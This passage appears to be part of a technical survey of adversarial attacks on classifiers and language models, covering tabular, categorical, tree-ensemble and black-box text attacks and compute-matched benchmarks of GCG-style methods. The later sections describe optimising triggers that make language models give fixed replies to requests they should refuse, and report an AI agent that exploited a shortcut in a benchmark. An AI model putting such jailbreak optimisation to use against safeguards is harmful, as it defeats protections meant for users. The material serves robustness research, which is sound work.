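*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of constraint. Some fields cannot be changed, others have upper and lower bounds, each has a type (continuous, whole-number or categorical), and some depend on other fields. Its four datasets cover phishing addresses, consumer loans, network traffic from infected computers (botnets) and patients in intensive care. The botnet records have 756 fields and 360 constraints on them.

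A gradient attack can treat a constraint as a penalty, a function that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For host-name length $h$ and address length $u$, a suitable penalty is $\max(0, h - u)$, which is 5 for the impossible address. The attacker then lowers

$$L(x) + \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x)$$

A penalty discourages rule violations but doesn't prevent them. If breaking a rule adds 1 to the penalty and lowers the attack loss by 3, their sum falls by 2 even though the resulting record is useless.

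When a rule defines one field in terms of others, the program can repair the record instead. Suppose a loan record lists debts of 2,000 and 3,000 and a total of 5,000. If the attack lowers the first debt to 1,000, the repair sets the total to 4,000. The new total can raise the attack loss, so the program has to evaluate the record again after the repair. In Simonetto and colleagues' attack, the repair comes after the step that moves the record back within the permitted distance of the original, so the repair can push the record out of range again. A final check rejects any record that is too far from the original or breaks a rule.

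This attack, Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (CAPGD), combines penalties and repairs. It also halves the step size when progress stalls, carries over part of the previous step, and starts once from the original record and once from a random one nearby. CPGD, an earlier gradient attack with penalties and a fixed schedule of step sizes, succeeded on only 132 records across all datasets and models. CAPGD succeeded on all of these and on 6,597 others that no other gradient attack solved.

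Repairs helped the attack only on the loan data. Simonetto and colleagues measure robust accuracy, the share of records the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and count an invalid record as a failed attack. For TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, robust accuracy on loans was 6.3% with repairs and 30.4% without them. Removing the repairs made no measurable difference on the phishing and intensive-care data. The adaptive step size mattered most on those two datasets. Without it, TabNet's robust accuracy on intensive-care records rose from 10.2% to 42.3%.

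### A gradient attack first, then a genetic search

CAPGD failed on every botnet record against each of five neural networks. A genetic search can still make progress on these records, because it needs no gradient and can compare invalid records by how badly they break the rules. MOEVA, the genetic search that Simonetto and colleagues use, creates 100 new records in each of 100 generations. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the same attacks to newer models, describes MOEVA as a search with three objectives. Such a search need not add the objectives together, so a large fall in attack loss can't simply cancel out a broken rule.

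Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on all records, then runs MOEVA on those where CAPGD failed. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, with run time in seconds in brackets, for TabNet and for STG, a network that learns which fields to use.

| Data and model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 (8) | 17.5 (165) | 11.0 (58) |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 72.6 (2) | 58.2 (90) | 58.0 (73) |
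| Loans, TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 (4) | 0.8 (68) | 0.4 (23) |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 (3) | 55.4 (60) | 53.6 (57) |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 (7) | 0.0 (157) | 0.0 (182) |
| Botnets, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 (5) | 95.3 (105) | 95.3 (119) |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 (5) | 13.9 (77) | 5.3 (25) |
| Intensive care, STG | 77.6 | 65.1 (3) | 68.8 (64) | 63.8 (59) |

If the gradient attack takes time $t_1$, the genetic search takes $t_2$ on all records, and a share $r$ of them survives the first stage, the combination should take about

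$$t_1 + r\,t_2$$

For TabNet on phishing data, the formula gives 8 + 0.21 × 165, or about 42 seconds. The measured time was 58 seconds, which suggests that some of the genetic search's run time doesn't shrink with the number of records. By the formula, the first stage saves time if it solves more than $t_1/t_2$ of the records, here about 5%. On the botnet data it solves none, so it only adds to the run time.

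The combination, CAA, also succeeds more often, because each attack works on some records where the other fails. Across all datasets and models, MOEVA had 953 successes that CAPGD and a third method both missed, and CAPGD had 477 that the other two missed. On the loan dataset, the VIME network had a robust accuracy of 24.1% against MOEVA alone and 2.4% against CAA.

High robust accuracy can mean that the search was too short. On the botnet data, two other networks, RLN and VIME, still had robust accuracies of 94.0% and 40.8% after 100 generations, but both fell to zero after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even after 1,000 generations. Increasing the gradient attack's steps from 10 to 100 had much less effect, lowering robust accuracy under CAA by at most 3.5 percentage points on any dataset and model.

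### Categorical fields

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, apply the Gumbel-softmax to records made up entirely of categories. Their attack, PCAA, gives each field $i$ a probability distribution $\pi_i$ over its categories and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}\big[L(x')\big] + \lambda \Big[\sum_i -\log \pi_i(x_i) - \zeta\Big]^+$$

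where $\pi_i(x_i)$ is the probability that the field keeps its original category and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. The second term limits the number of changed fields. Since $-\log p$ is never less than $1 - p$, the sum is at least as large as the expected number of changes.

However, the limit gives disproportionate weight to changes that are nearly certain. A field with a 99% probability of changing adds 4.61 to the sum, while one with a 50% probability adds only 0.69. One nearly certain change thus counts as much as six or seven fields at 50%, which would produce more than three changes on average. To compensate, the attack tries several values of $\zeta$ and draws 100 records for each. It succeeds if any of these records fools the model within the true limit.

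Xu and colleagues compared PCAA with a version of Greedy Attack and with a search that picks the same fields but tries every combination of new categories for them. Intrusion records have 20 fields with 1,103 categories each, and gene sequences have 60 fields with five categories each. The table gives success rates in per cent, with times in seconds in brackets.

| Data and permitted changes | Greedy | Every combination | PCAA |
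|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion records, 1 | 66.1 (35) | 66.1 (39) | 67.6 (14) |
| Intrusion records, 2 | 71.3 (38) | 81.2 (2,028) | 80.5 (14) |
| Intrusion records, 5 | 91.2 (43) | over 10 hours | 96.6 (15) |
| Gene sequences, 2 | 74.4 (0.9) | 79.0 (1.0) | 79.3 (2.8) |
| Gene sequences, 5 | 83.7 (0.9) | 92.6 (8.3) | 92.9 (3.0) |

Five fields with five categories each have only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations, and trying them all takes a few seconds. With 1,103 categories per field, two fields have 1.2 million combinations and three have 1.3 billion, so the relaxation becomes much more attractive.

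The comparison also gives a rough measure of how much greedy search loses. In the eight cases where the attacker could make at least two changes and the exhaustive search finished, greedy search fell short of it by 4.6 to 9.9 percentage points. The true shortfall can be larger, because the exhaustive search looks only at fields picked in advance. A third dataset consisted of news items, in which the attacker could change single characters. With one change allowed, PCAA succeeded in 46.3% of cases and the exhaustive search in 41.2%, so the exhaustive search had picked the wrong position for at least 5% of the items.

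Using gradients to pick the fields, instead of testing them, was faster but less successful. With one permitted change in the intrusion records, the search time fell from 39 seconds to 2, and the success rate fell from 66.1% to 41.5%.

Like GBDA, PCAA draws each position independently, so it can pair a city with the wrong country. According to Simonetto and colleagues, PCAA does not support constraints between fields.

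### Exact search on tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a field is below 0.5, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total determines the class. A tiny change to a field usually changes no test result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient-based attacks no direction in which to change the input.

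Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the smallest change that flips an ensemble's answer by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers exist for it. A variable $p$ is 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 otherwise. A variable $l_k$ is 1 if the record ends up at leaf $k$. Three groups of conditions tie them together:

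1. Exactly one leaf in each tree is active, so the leaf variables of a tree add up to 1.
2. A leaf can be active only if the answers lead to it. For every question,

$$\sum_{k \in \text{yes}} l_k \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{k \in \text{no}} l_k$$

where the sums run over the leaves on the two sides of the question.

3. The values of the active leaves add up to a total with the sign that the attacker wants.

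The solver minimises the cost of the changes subject to these conditions. Dependencies between fields are easy to add as further conditions. For example, if a record represents a category with several yes-or-no features, an equation can require that exactly one of them is 1. A gradient attack would have to handle this requirement with a penalty or a repair step, but the solver only returns records that satisfy it.

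The problem is NP-hard, as it is for arbitrary classifiers. Kantchelian and colleagues start from a logic puzzle in which every clause must be true, and build one tree per clause. Each tree contributes +1 if its clause is true and minus the number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, a single false one contributes −13, which the other 12 can't outweigh, so the total is positive only if all the clauses are true. Even finding an input with a positive total is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

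Trained ensembles were much easier to attack. On images of handwritten twos and sixes, the solver found the optimal changes for an ensemble of 1,000 trees. Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree ensembles needed smaller changes than any other model they tested, including a neural network, under every distance measure they used. They then trained a second ensemble on more than 11 million altered images, and the solver had not finished with it after a day.

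A greedy search gives faster results by changing the most helpful field at each step. The trees' structure makes it possible to find the exact best change quickly. The program walks down each tree once, tracks which single change would lead to each branch, and abandons a branch as soon as it requires two changes. With 1,000 trees, each four questions deep, the program visits at most 31,000 questions and leaves. Testing up to 15,000 possible changes one by one would mean answering about 60 million questions.

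Greedy search can still miss the smallest change, because it does not consider leaves that require two changes. Kantchelian and colleagues report the optimal distances in their comparison of models, but they do not report how many more pixels the greedy search has to change.

### The cheapest change with a guarantee

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) describes the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is a valid record, and each edge is a permitted change with a cost, which can be a sum of money. Because the graph contains only valid records, the search doesn't need to penalize or repair impossible ones.

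They search this graph with A\*, an algorithm that always continues from the record with the lowest value of

$$\text{cost so far} + h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ estimates the cost still needed to fool the classifier. If $h$ never overestimates, the first successful record that the search takes from its queue is the cheapest. Suppose it took one with a cost of 5 although another with a cost of 4 existed. Some record on the way to the cheaper one would still be waiting with a value of at most 4, and the search would have taken that one first.

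The estimate comes from a continuous relaxation, which lets the attacker change features by fractions. Whole changes are still allowed, so the relaxed cost never exceeds the real one. For example, suppose the attacker has to lower a linear classifier's score by 3 points, and the largest weight on its binary features is 1.2. Each flip removes at most 1.2 points, so the attacker needs at least 2.5 flips. A\* uses only the cost of the relaxed solution, so the solution itself doesn't have to work after rounding.

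For a deep network, calculating the relaxed cost can take too much computation. Any lower bound can be used instead, but the looser it is, the more records the search has to visit. An attacker can also multiply $h$ by a weight. A weight of 2, for example, usually speeds up the search and still guarantees a cost of at most twice the minimum.

To show why a search needs such an estimate, Kulynych and colleagues imagine a detector of automated Twitter accounts with two features, the account's age in days and its number of replies. With at most 30 steps up or down per feature, they calculate $4^{30}$ nodes, which would take 36 years to visit at one per nanosecond. But this figure counts paths, and there are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts, so a search that remembers which accounts it has visited would finish at once. Exhaustive search does become impractical with more features, since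 20 features with ten values each allow $10^{20}$ records.

Simonetto and colleagues tested a version of this graph search, BF\*, on their tabular data. They sorted numbers into 150 bins and stopped the search after 100 iterations, so the result is not guaranteed to be optimal. On intensive-care records, BF\* took almost three hours to lower TabNet's robust accuracy from 79.7% to 73.1%, while CAA lowered it to 5.3% in 25 seconds. BF\* beat CAA in only one of 20 combinations of data and model, by 0.6 percentage points, and took more than three times as long to do so.

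## How success depends on queries and computation

A longer genetic search on the botnet records completely defeated two networks that had partly withstood a shorter one. A success rate therefore means little without the attack's budget. Attackers can measure that budget in queries, FLOPs or time, and which method performs best can depend on the measure.

### The computation in one step

A forward pass through a language model takes about $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of weights outside the embeddings. A backward pass takes about $4N$. *Claudini* (2026), a comparison of attack methods at fixed budgets, uses this estimate for all input and output tokens, and counts only forward passes for methods that compute no gradient. For a GCG step with 512 candidates, the total per token is

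$$\underbrace{2N + 4N}_{\text{gradient}} + \underbrace{512 \times 2N}_{\text{candidates}} = 1{,}030N$$

The gradient accounts for only 0.6% of this, but computing it requires access to the model's weights. An attacker who has only the outputs can't compute it, however much computation is available.

| Procedure | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| One relaxation step | $6N$ |
| One relaxation step that also runs the model on the rounded tokens | $8N$ |
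| One random-search step with 32 candidates | $64N$ |
| One GCG step with 512 candidates | $1{,}030N$ |
| Complete GBDA attack: 100 steps with 10 samples each, then 100 real texts | $6{,}200N$ |
| Complete GCG run of 500 steps | $515{,}000N$ |

A GCG step takes about 170 times as much computation as a relaxation step. A complete GBDA attack takes about as much as six GCG steps, not counting the language model that keeps its texts fluent. But a relaxation step only adjusts the weights on candidate tokens, while a GCG step ends with a token swap whose true loss the attacker knows.

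The computation an attack needs also depends on where the attacker's tokens are placed. If they come at the end of a text, the program can store its results for the unchanged beginning and reuse them for every candidate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that attacks at the start of a text needed much more computation because they couldn't reuse results this way.

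Running times can differ a lot from these counts. In timings by Wang et al. and Ciosek et al., computing the gradient took far more than 0.6% of a step's time. A graphics processor works more efficiently on a large batch than on a single backward pass, which may explain part of the difference.

### Search methods with the same permitted swaps

Yoo and colleagues kept the permitted swaps fixed, whereas papers that propose a new search often change them too. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. The strictest rule permits only swaps between close neighbours in an embedding space.

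| Method | BERT, restaurant reviews, strictest swaps | LSTM, restaurant reviews, WordNet | BERT, sentence pairs, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 74.6% (98) | 82.6% (30) |
| Order by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 75.3% (97) | 68.4% (25) |
| Order by masking | 33.2% (187) | 75.8% (204) | 85.1% (47) |
| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 80.0% (982) | 87.3% (77) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 82.3% (6,240) | 89.4% (125) |
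| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 78.5% (7,245) | 89.0% (477) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 84.4% (17,145) | 89.1% (398) |

On the LSTM, the particle swarm used 175 times as many queries as random order and gained less than ten percentage points.

These runs had no limit on queries. Yoo and colleagues also calculated success rates under a range of limits, up to 20,000 queries per restaurant review and 3,000 per film review or sentence pair. On both kinds of review, importance ranking had the highest success rate at small query budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook it at larger ones. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm had lower success rates.

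The 20-word text with 15 substitutes per word shows why the curves cross. Masking uses 20 queries to rank the words and 15 to test substitutes for the first one, so it makes its first swap after 35 queries. Greedy search needs 300 queries to make its first swap, and by then masking has tested the substitutes for 18 of the 20 words. But if the label still hasn't changed, masking has almost nothing left to try, while greedy search can choose each further swap based on the earlier ones.

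At the smallest query budgets, random order beats masking because it uses no queries for ranking and can make a swap after 15 queries. Ordering by gradient has the same advantage.

The gap widens as texts get longer. In a text of 200 words, five swaps take 275 queries with masking and 14,850 with greedy search. The measured query counts followed the same pattern. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for anything longer than a few sentences.

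The sentence pairs were an exception, because ranking often didn't repay its initial queries. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ permitted substitutes each, a single swap takes $WT$ queries with greedy search and $W + T$ with masking. Masking saves queries only if

$$T > \frac{W}{W-1}$$

which is just over one substitute per word. Many swaps fail the checks on meaning and grammar, so the average can easily be lower. With WordNet synonyms, greedy search needed 19 queries per success on the sentence pairs and masking needed 30. With the more permissive HowNet, greedy search needed 77 and masking 47.

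### Estimated gradients against simple heuristics

An attacker who receives only scores can try to estimate the gradient from them. In attacks on images, a program can change a pixel slightly in both directions and compare the outputs. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, adapted this idea to text in an attack called DiscreteZOO. It submits several neighbours of the current token $t$ and measures how much the loss changes per unit of distance. It then moves the embedding accordingly:

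$$e_{\text{new}} = e(t) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}} \frac{L(k) - L(t)}{\lVert e(k) - e(t) \rVert}\, u_k$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of sampled neighbours, $u_k$ is the direction from $t$ to $k$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. Finally, the program picks the real token nearest to the new point.

In the three-token example, the attacker starts at $a$ and samples $b$ and $c$. The loss changes by −0.6 per unit of distance towards $b$ and by +0.2 towards $c$, so the estimated gradient is their average, −0.2. With a step size of 5, the embedding moves from 0 to 1, which is the embedding of $b$. But the attacker has already submitted $b$ and found that it has the lowest loss, so the estimate adds nothing. It can help only if it leads to a token outside the sample.

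Berger and colleagues noticed that the sample often contained a token that changed the label, so they let the attack stop as soon as it found one. They compared it with Yoo's searches and with much simpler rules that pick a random neighbour, the closest one or the farthest one at each position. A rule called continued sampling keeps trying random neighbours, possibly several times at the same position, and keeps those that help.

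The next table shows results on film reviews. The strict condition uses the strictest of Yoo's swap sets. The loose condition allows any of the 50 nearest neighbours, without checks on meaning or grammar.

| Method | Strict: success (queries) | Loose: success (queries) | Loose: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 20.6% (35) | 100% (1,112) | 9.2% |
| Order by masking | 17.8% (30) | 99.6% (154) | 16.6% |
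| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% (33) | 97.9% (119) | 17.8% |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% (5) | 78.3% (11) | 27.1% |
| Random neighbour | 11.5% (5) | 68.3% (12) | 50.6% |
| Continued sampling | 17.3% (15) | 98.7% (16) | 37.5% |

Strict rules left very little to search. Words in the embedding space had an average of 0.72 permitted neighbours, or 2.63 among words with at least one, and the checks removed some of these. DiscreteZOO could sample up to ten, so it usually covered every option. Its success rate on the film reviews didn't vary between runs, even though it samples at random. Under loose rules, nearly every method succeeded, so the success rate was again a poor way to compare them.

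Berger and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy and their constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. The methods still differ in how many words they change. Under loose constraints, continued sampling used 70 times fewer queries than greedy search but changed four times as many words, so greedy search is much better if the text should stay close to the original. DiscreteZOO's small saving over masking may come from stopping early rather than from the estimated gradient.

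### Learning from earlier queries

Importance ranking measures each word once and then ignores what later queries reveal about it. Bayesian optimisation uses every past result to choose the next query. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, built an attack on this principle, the Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA). It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that predicts the loss of untested texts and how uncertain each prediction is. The model treats two texts $x$ and $x'$ as similar if they share many words:

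$$K(x, x') = \sigma^2 \prod_i \exp\left(-\frac{\mathbf{1}[x_i \neq x'_i]}{\beta_i}\right)$$

The indicator is 1 if the texts differ at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. The attack estimates each $\beta_i$ from its queries and updates the estimate as new results come in. A small $\beta_i$ marks an important position. A difference at position $i$ lowers the similarity by 86% if $\beta_i = 0.5$, but by only 10% if $\beta_i = 10$.

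To choose its next queries, BBA considers texts one swap away from the best so far. It prefers those with the highest expected improvement,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L_{\text{best}} - L(x'),\, 0)\big]$$

so a text with a mediocre prediction can still be worth a query if the prediction is very uncertain. It submits several texts at a time and picks them to differ from one another. Once a text fools the classifier, BBA uses further queries to look for one with fewer changes.

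Lee and colleagues compared BBA with each competing attack, using that attack's own swap set. TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the model's output. LSH combines word scores from an attention model with hashing. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) introduced LSH and reports that it uses 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks. The table again gives success rates, with average queries in brackets.

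| Data, target and swaps | Rival | Rival's result | BBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, BERT, WordNet | PWWS | 57.1% (367) | 77.4% (217) |
| News, BERT, embedding neighbours | TextFooler | 84.7% (346) | 96.0% (154) |
| Restaurant reviews, BERT, WordNet | LSH | 92.6% (389) | 98.8% (271) |
| Long film reviews, BERT, HowNet | Particle swarm | 100% (113,343) | 100% (352) |
| Protein sequences, LSTM | TextFooler | 83.8% (619) | 99.8% (285) |

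BBA and LSH both require computation that a query count leaves out. LSH needs an attention model trained on other classification data. BBA has to fit a Gaussian process, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of past results, so ten times as many results take 1,000 times as long. Lee and colleagues limit this time by optimising one block of words at a time and fitting the model to a limited sample of results. On restaurant reviews, BBA still found successful texts faster than PWWS, but the target was XLNet-large, a large language model. With a small LSTM that answers almost instantly, fitting would take up a larger share of the running time.

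### How the counting can reverse a ranking

Yoo and colleagues average queries over successful attacks, while Lee and colleagues average over all texts they attack. Suppose method A succeeds on 60 of 100 texts with 50 queries each and stops after 500 queries on each of the others. Method B succeeds on the same 60 with 50 queries each and on another 30 with 400 each, and stops after 500 on each of the last ten. Averaged over successes, A uses 50 queries and B uses 167. Averaged over all texts, A uses 230 and B uses 200. B does at least as well as A on every text, but averaging only over successes makes it appear to need more than three times as many queries.

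Comparing average query counts is fairer when the average includes only texts on which both attacks succeed. On the news data with WordNet swaps, BBA and PWWS both succeeded on 262 of 500 texts. BBA averaged 154 queries on these texts and PWWS averaged 311, so BBA's advantage was somewhat larger than over all texts.

Stopping rules have a similar effect. On film reviews with WordNet swaps, BBA needed 25 queries without its final search for fewer changes and 94 with it. A rival attack that used 50 queries and stopped at the first wrong label would look less efficient than BBA by the first count and more efficient by the second.

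### Newer tests and larger classifiers

The comparisons from 2020 to 2022 used LSTMs and models of roughly BERT's size, with at most a few hundred million weights. Later work with low query limits supports the main pattern. *BufferSearch* (2023) limited attacks on BERT to between 30 and 750 queries for short film reviews and between 100 and 2,500 for longer texts. Its method fooled the classifier several times as often as TextFooler and PWWS at the lowest limits, but their success rates converged as the limits rose.

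*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) reduces the number of queries needed to rank words at the start of an attack. It uses binary search to look for an influential word, repeatedly halving the text and storing the probabilities it obtains. If each halving takes two queries, finding one word among 128 takes 14 queries instead of 128. Across three datasets and five classifiers, the method reduced the average number of queries by up to 60%, with a smaller drop in attack success.

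Howe and colleagues varied the size of the target far more, from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. They trained the Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models as classifiers and attacked them with GCG, BEAST and random tokens. Success rose smoothly with computation for every attack and model family. Larger Pythia models needed more GCG steps to reach the same success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. A larger model always took more FLOPs to attack, because each pass through it takes more.

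Larger models weren't always harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

To compare models fairly, Howe and colleagues divide the attack's computation by the computation used in pretraining. Pretraining takes about $6N$ operations per token, so $N$ cancels out. The Pythia models each read about 300 billion tokens. For a 100-token email, one GCG step with 512 candidates takes

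$$\frac{1{,}030N \times 100}{6N \times 300 \times 10^9} \approx 6 \times 10^{-8}$$

of the pretraining computation. An attack with a millionth of the pretraining computation, or about 17 such steps, fooled the spam classifiers half the time. After a small amount of training on attacked examples, the same budget succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when the defender doubled this training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to keep a 2% success rate, at every model size tested.

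### Budgets with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels can replace random words until the label changes, then use the remaining queries to restore as much of the original meaning as possible. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared five such attacks on BERT at fixed query budgets. All five begin in the same way and apparently have the same success rate at each budget, so they differ only in how much of the text they change. The paper also scored TextFooler and TextBugger, which both use importance ranking.

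| Data | Queries allowed | TextFooler | TextBugger | Label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 13.7% | 32.6% | 90.7% |
| Short film reviews | 150 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 94.6% |
| News | 100 | 16.1% | 23.9% | 78.0% |
| News | 300 | 55.9% | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 40.3% | 44.8% | 87.3% |
| Long film reviews | 1,000 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 93.3% |

With 50 queries, the label-only attacks succeeded more often than TextFooler, despite having less information, because they changed more words. They changed between 14% and 31% of the words in short film reviews, while TextFooler changed 11% in the few reviews where it succeeded. TextFooler used about 20 of its 50 queries to rank words.

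The new attack, LBA, changed the fewest words of the five. It proposes a random swap at a position that the initial text has already changed, then scores the result for similarity, fluency and how often changes at that position have coincided with a wrong label. It queries the target only with proposals that pass a randomised test on this score, so it replaces queries with local computation. Its advantage shrinks as the number of queries allowed grows. On news, LBA changed 14.3% of the words with 100 queries, compared with 25.4% for the best rival, and 12.7% with 300 queries, compared with 14.9%.

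Many of the attacks counted as successes changed the text's meaning. Ten volunteers gave LBA's altered short film reviews their original label only 70.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the long ones. LBA also worked on larger models used as sentiment classifiers, succeeding with 50 queries on 89.6% of short film reviews for Llama-2 and 71.7% for a version of GPT-4o.

### Matching the method to the budget

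The following choices apply to classifiers. The query ranges are rough because they depend on text length and the number of permitted swaps.

| Access | Budget per text | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 50 to 1,000 queries | Random start, then LBA | Changes many words and often the meaning |
| Scores | Fewer queries than the text has words | Random order, or BinarySelect | Lower success |
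| Scores, about one permitted swap per word or fewer | Tens of queries | Greedy search without ranking | Becomes expensive if more swaps are allowed |
| Scores | Hundreds of queries | Masking or deletion; BBA if the target is slow | Masking fixes the order early; BBA needs local computation |
| Scores | Thousands of queries | Greedy or beam search | Queries grow with the square of the length |
| Scores, long texts | Tens of thousands of queries | Particle swarm | Small gain for many more queries |
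| Gradients | A few thousand $N$ operations per token | Relaxation with sampling of real texts | Rounding gap |
| Gradients | Hundreds of thousands of $N$ operations per token | GCG | Nearly all computation goes into checking candidates |

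## Method rankings at equal computation

One standard GCG run uses as much computation as about 86,000 relaxation steps, or 8,000 steps of a random search with 32 candidates per step. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare methods at the same number of FLOPs. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 methods with ordinary sentences as targets, and *Claudini* ran 33 with random tokens as targets. In both, the best published methods were variants of GCG. The two benchmarks' results for relaxations and for searches without gradients seem to conflict.

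### Ordinary sentences as targets

Each of Ben-Tov and Sharif's tasks pairs a fixed reply in ordinary language with a request that a language model should refuse. The method has to find a 20-token trigger that makes this reply as probable as possible. There are 180 tasks, one for each combination of 15 requests, three random seeds and four models of 8 to 26 billion weights. Each run ended when the method finished or reached 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly the computation of a standard GCG run.

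In each task, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods by the lowest attack loss each reached, and they averaged each method's ranks across tasks. If all 14 methods were equally good, every mean rank would be close to 7.5. The table shows four closely related methods. PAL is a 2024 variant of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently, and RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. A step with $c$ candidates takes $2Nc$ operations per token, plus $6N$ if it computes a gradient.

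| Method | Source of the shortlist | Candidates per step | Operations per token and step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | $262N$ | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient with momentum | 256 | $518N$ | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | $1{,}030N$ | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers | 32 | $64N$ | about 5 |

The relaxations GBDA and PEZ and the beam searches BEAST and AdvDecoding ranked ahead of only HotFlip by loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the methods by the word overlap between the model's reply and the target, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by loss.

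To decide which differences could be due to chance, they used the Nemenyi test, which has a single threshold for all pairs of methods. For $k$ methods and $r$ tasks, two mean ranks differ significantly if they are further apart than

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6r}}$$

where $q$ is a constant, about 3.35 for 14 methods at the usual 5% level. With 180 tasks the threshold is 1.48 ranks. PAL's lead over GCG is just large enough, but MAC's is not. GCG and RAL are only about half a rank apart, which is compatible with no difference at all but also with a real lead of more than a rank.

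The formula treats the 180 tasks as independent, although the three runs with the same model and request are probably correlated. If each combination of model and request counted as one task, there would be 60 tasks and the threshold would rise to 2.56 ranks, well above PAL's lead. Averaging the three runs might also increase that lead, so we can't tell whether the lead would still be significant.

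### Smaller budgets and another kind of model

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the methods by the best trigger each had found at earlier points in its run. PAL came first and HotFlip last at every budget. The rankings after 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs correlated with the final ranking at 0.98 and 0.91. After 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a thirtieth of the full budget, the correlation was only 0.58. By then RAL had taken about 270 steps and GCG only about 17, too few to have replaced all 20 tokens of its random starting trigger.

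Beam search ranked higher at small budgets than at large ones. It builds a complete trigger with less than a tenth of the full budget and then stops, while the other methods keep improving theirs. But even at small budgets, both beam searches ranked below PAL, RAL and MAC, so an attacker with little computation would do better with one of those three.

A second comparison used four embedding models, which turn a passage into a vector so that a search engine can match it with queries. The attacker adds 30 tokens to a passage to move its vector as close as possible to the average vector of the queries on a topic. Four models, eight topics and three seeds give 96 tasks, each with a budget of about 350 GCG steps. PAL had a mean rank of 2.31, MAC 2.48 and GCG 3.14. With fewer tasks, the threshold for a significant difference is 2.03 ranks, so the differences among these three are not significant.

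The correlation between the rankings on embedding models and language models was 0.94. This is strong evidence that the same methods tend to do well on both, but weaker evidence about any single method. One of the 14 methods could move about four places without lowering the correlation much below 0.94, so RAL may not have come close to GCG again.

A method's mean rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL's 128 candidates with MAC's momentum to make McPAL, and added it to both comparisons. On the embedding models, PAL's mean rank worsened from 2.31 to 2.94. PAL drops one place in each task where McPAL beats it, so if PAL's runs stayed the same, McPAL beat it in about 63% of tasks. McPAL had the best mean rank in both comparisons, but its lead over PAL and MAC was not significant in either.

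### Random tokens as targets

For its random-target test, *Claudini* draws ten tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, and each method must find a 15-token input that makes the model output them. No request or other text surrounds the input. The budget is 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the test covers five models. Because the target tokens are random, a method can't use meaning or grammar to help find the input, so the result depends more on how well it searches.

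Low-loss inputs exist because a model can repeat ten tokens from its input. One of the AI agents that the team used to design new methods noticed this and started its search from the target. On Qwen-2.5, it reached an average loss of 0.04 on unseen targets. The team excluded this shortcut from the main comparison, but the result shows that a high loss on this model comes from the search, not from the lack of a suitable input.

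The table lists the attack loss for nine methods, each with its default settings. Simplex descent is the projected gradient descent of Geisler and colleagues, and ADC is the relaxation that gradually concentrates its weights on fewer tokens.

| Method | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-2 | Gemma 7B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.17 | 3.85 |
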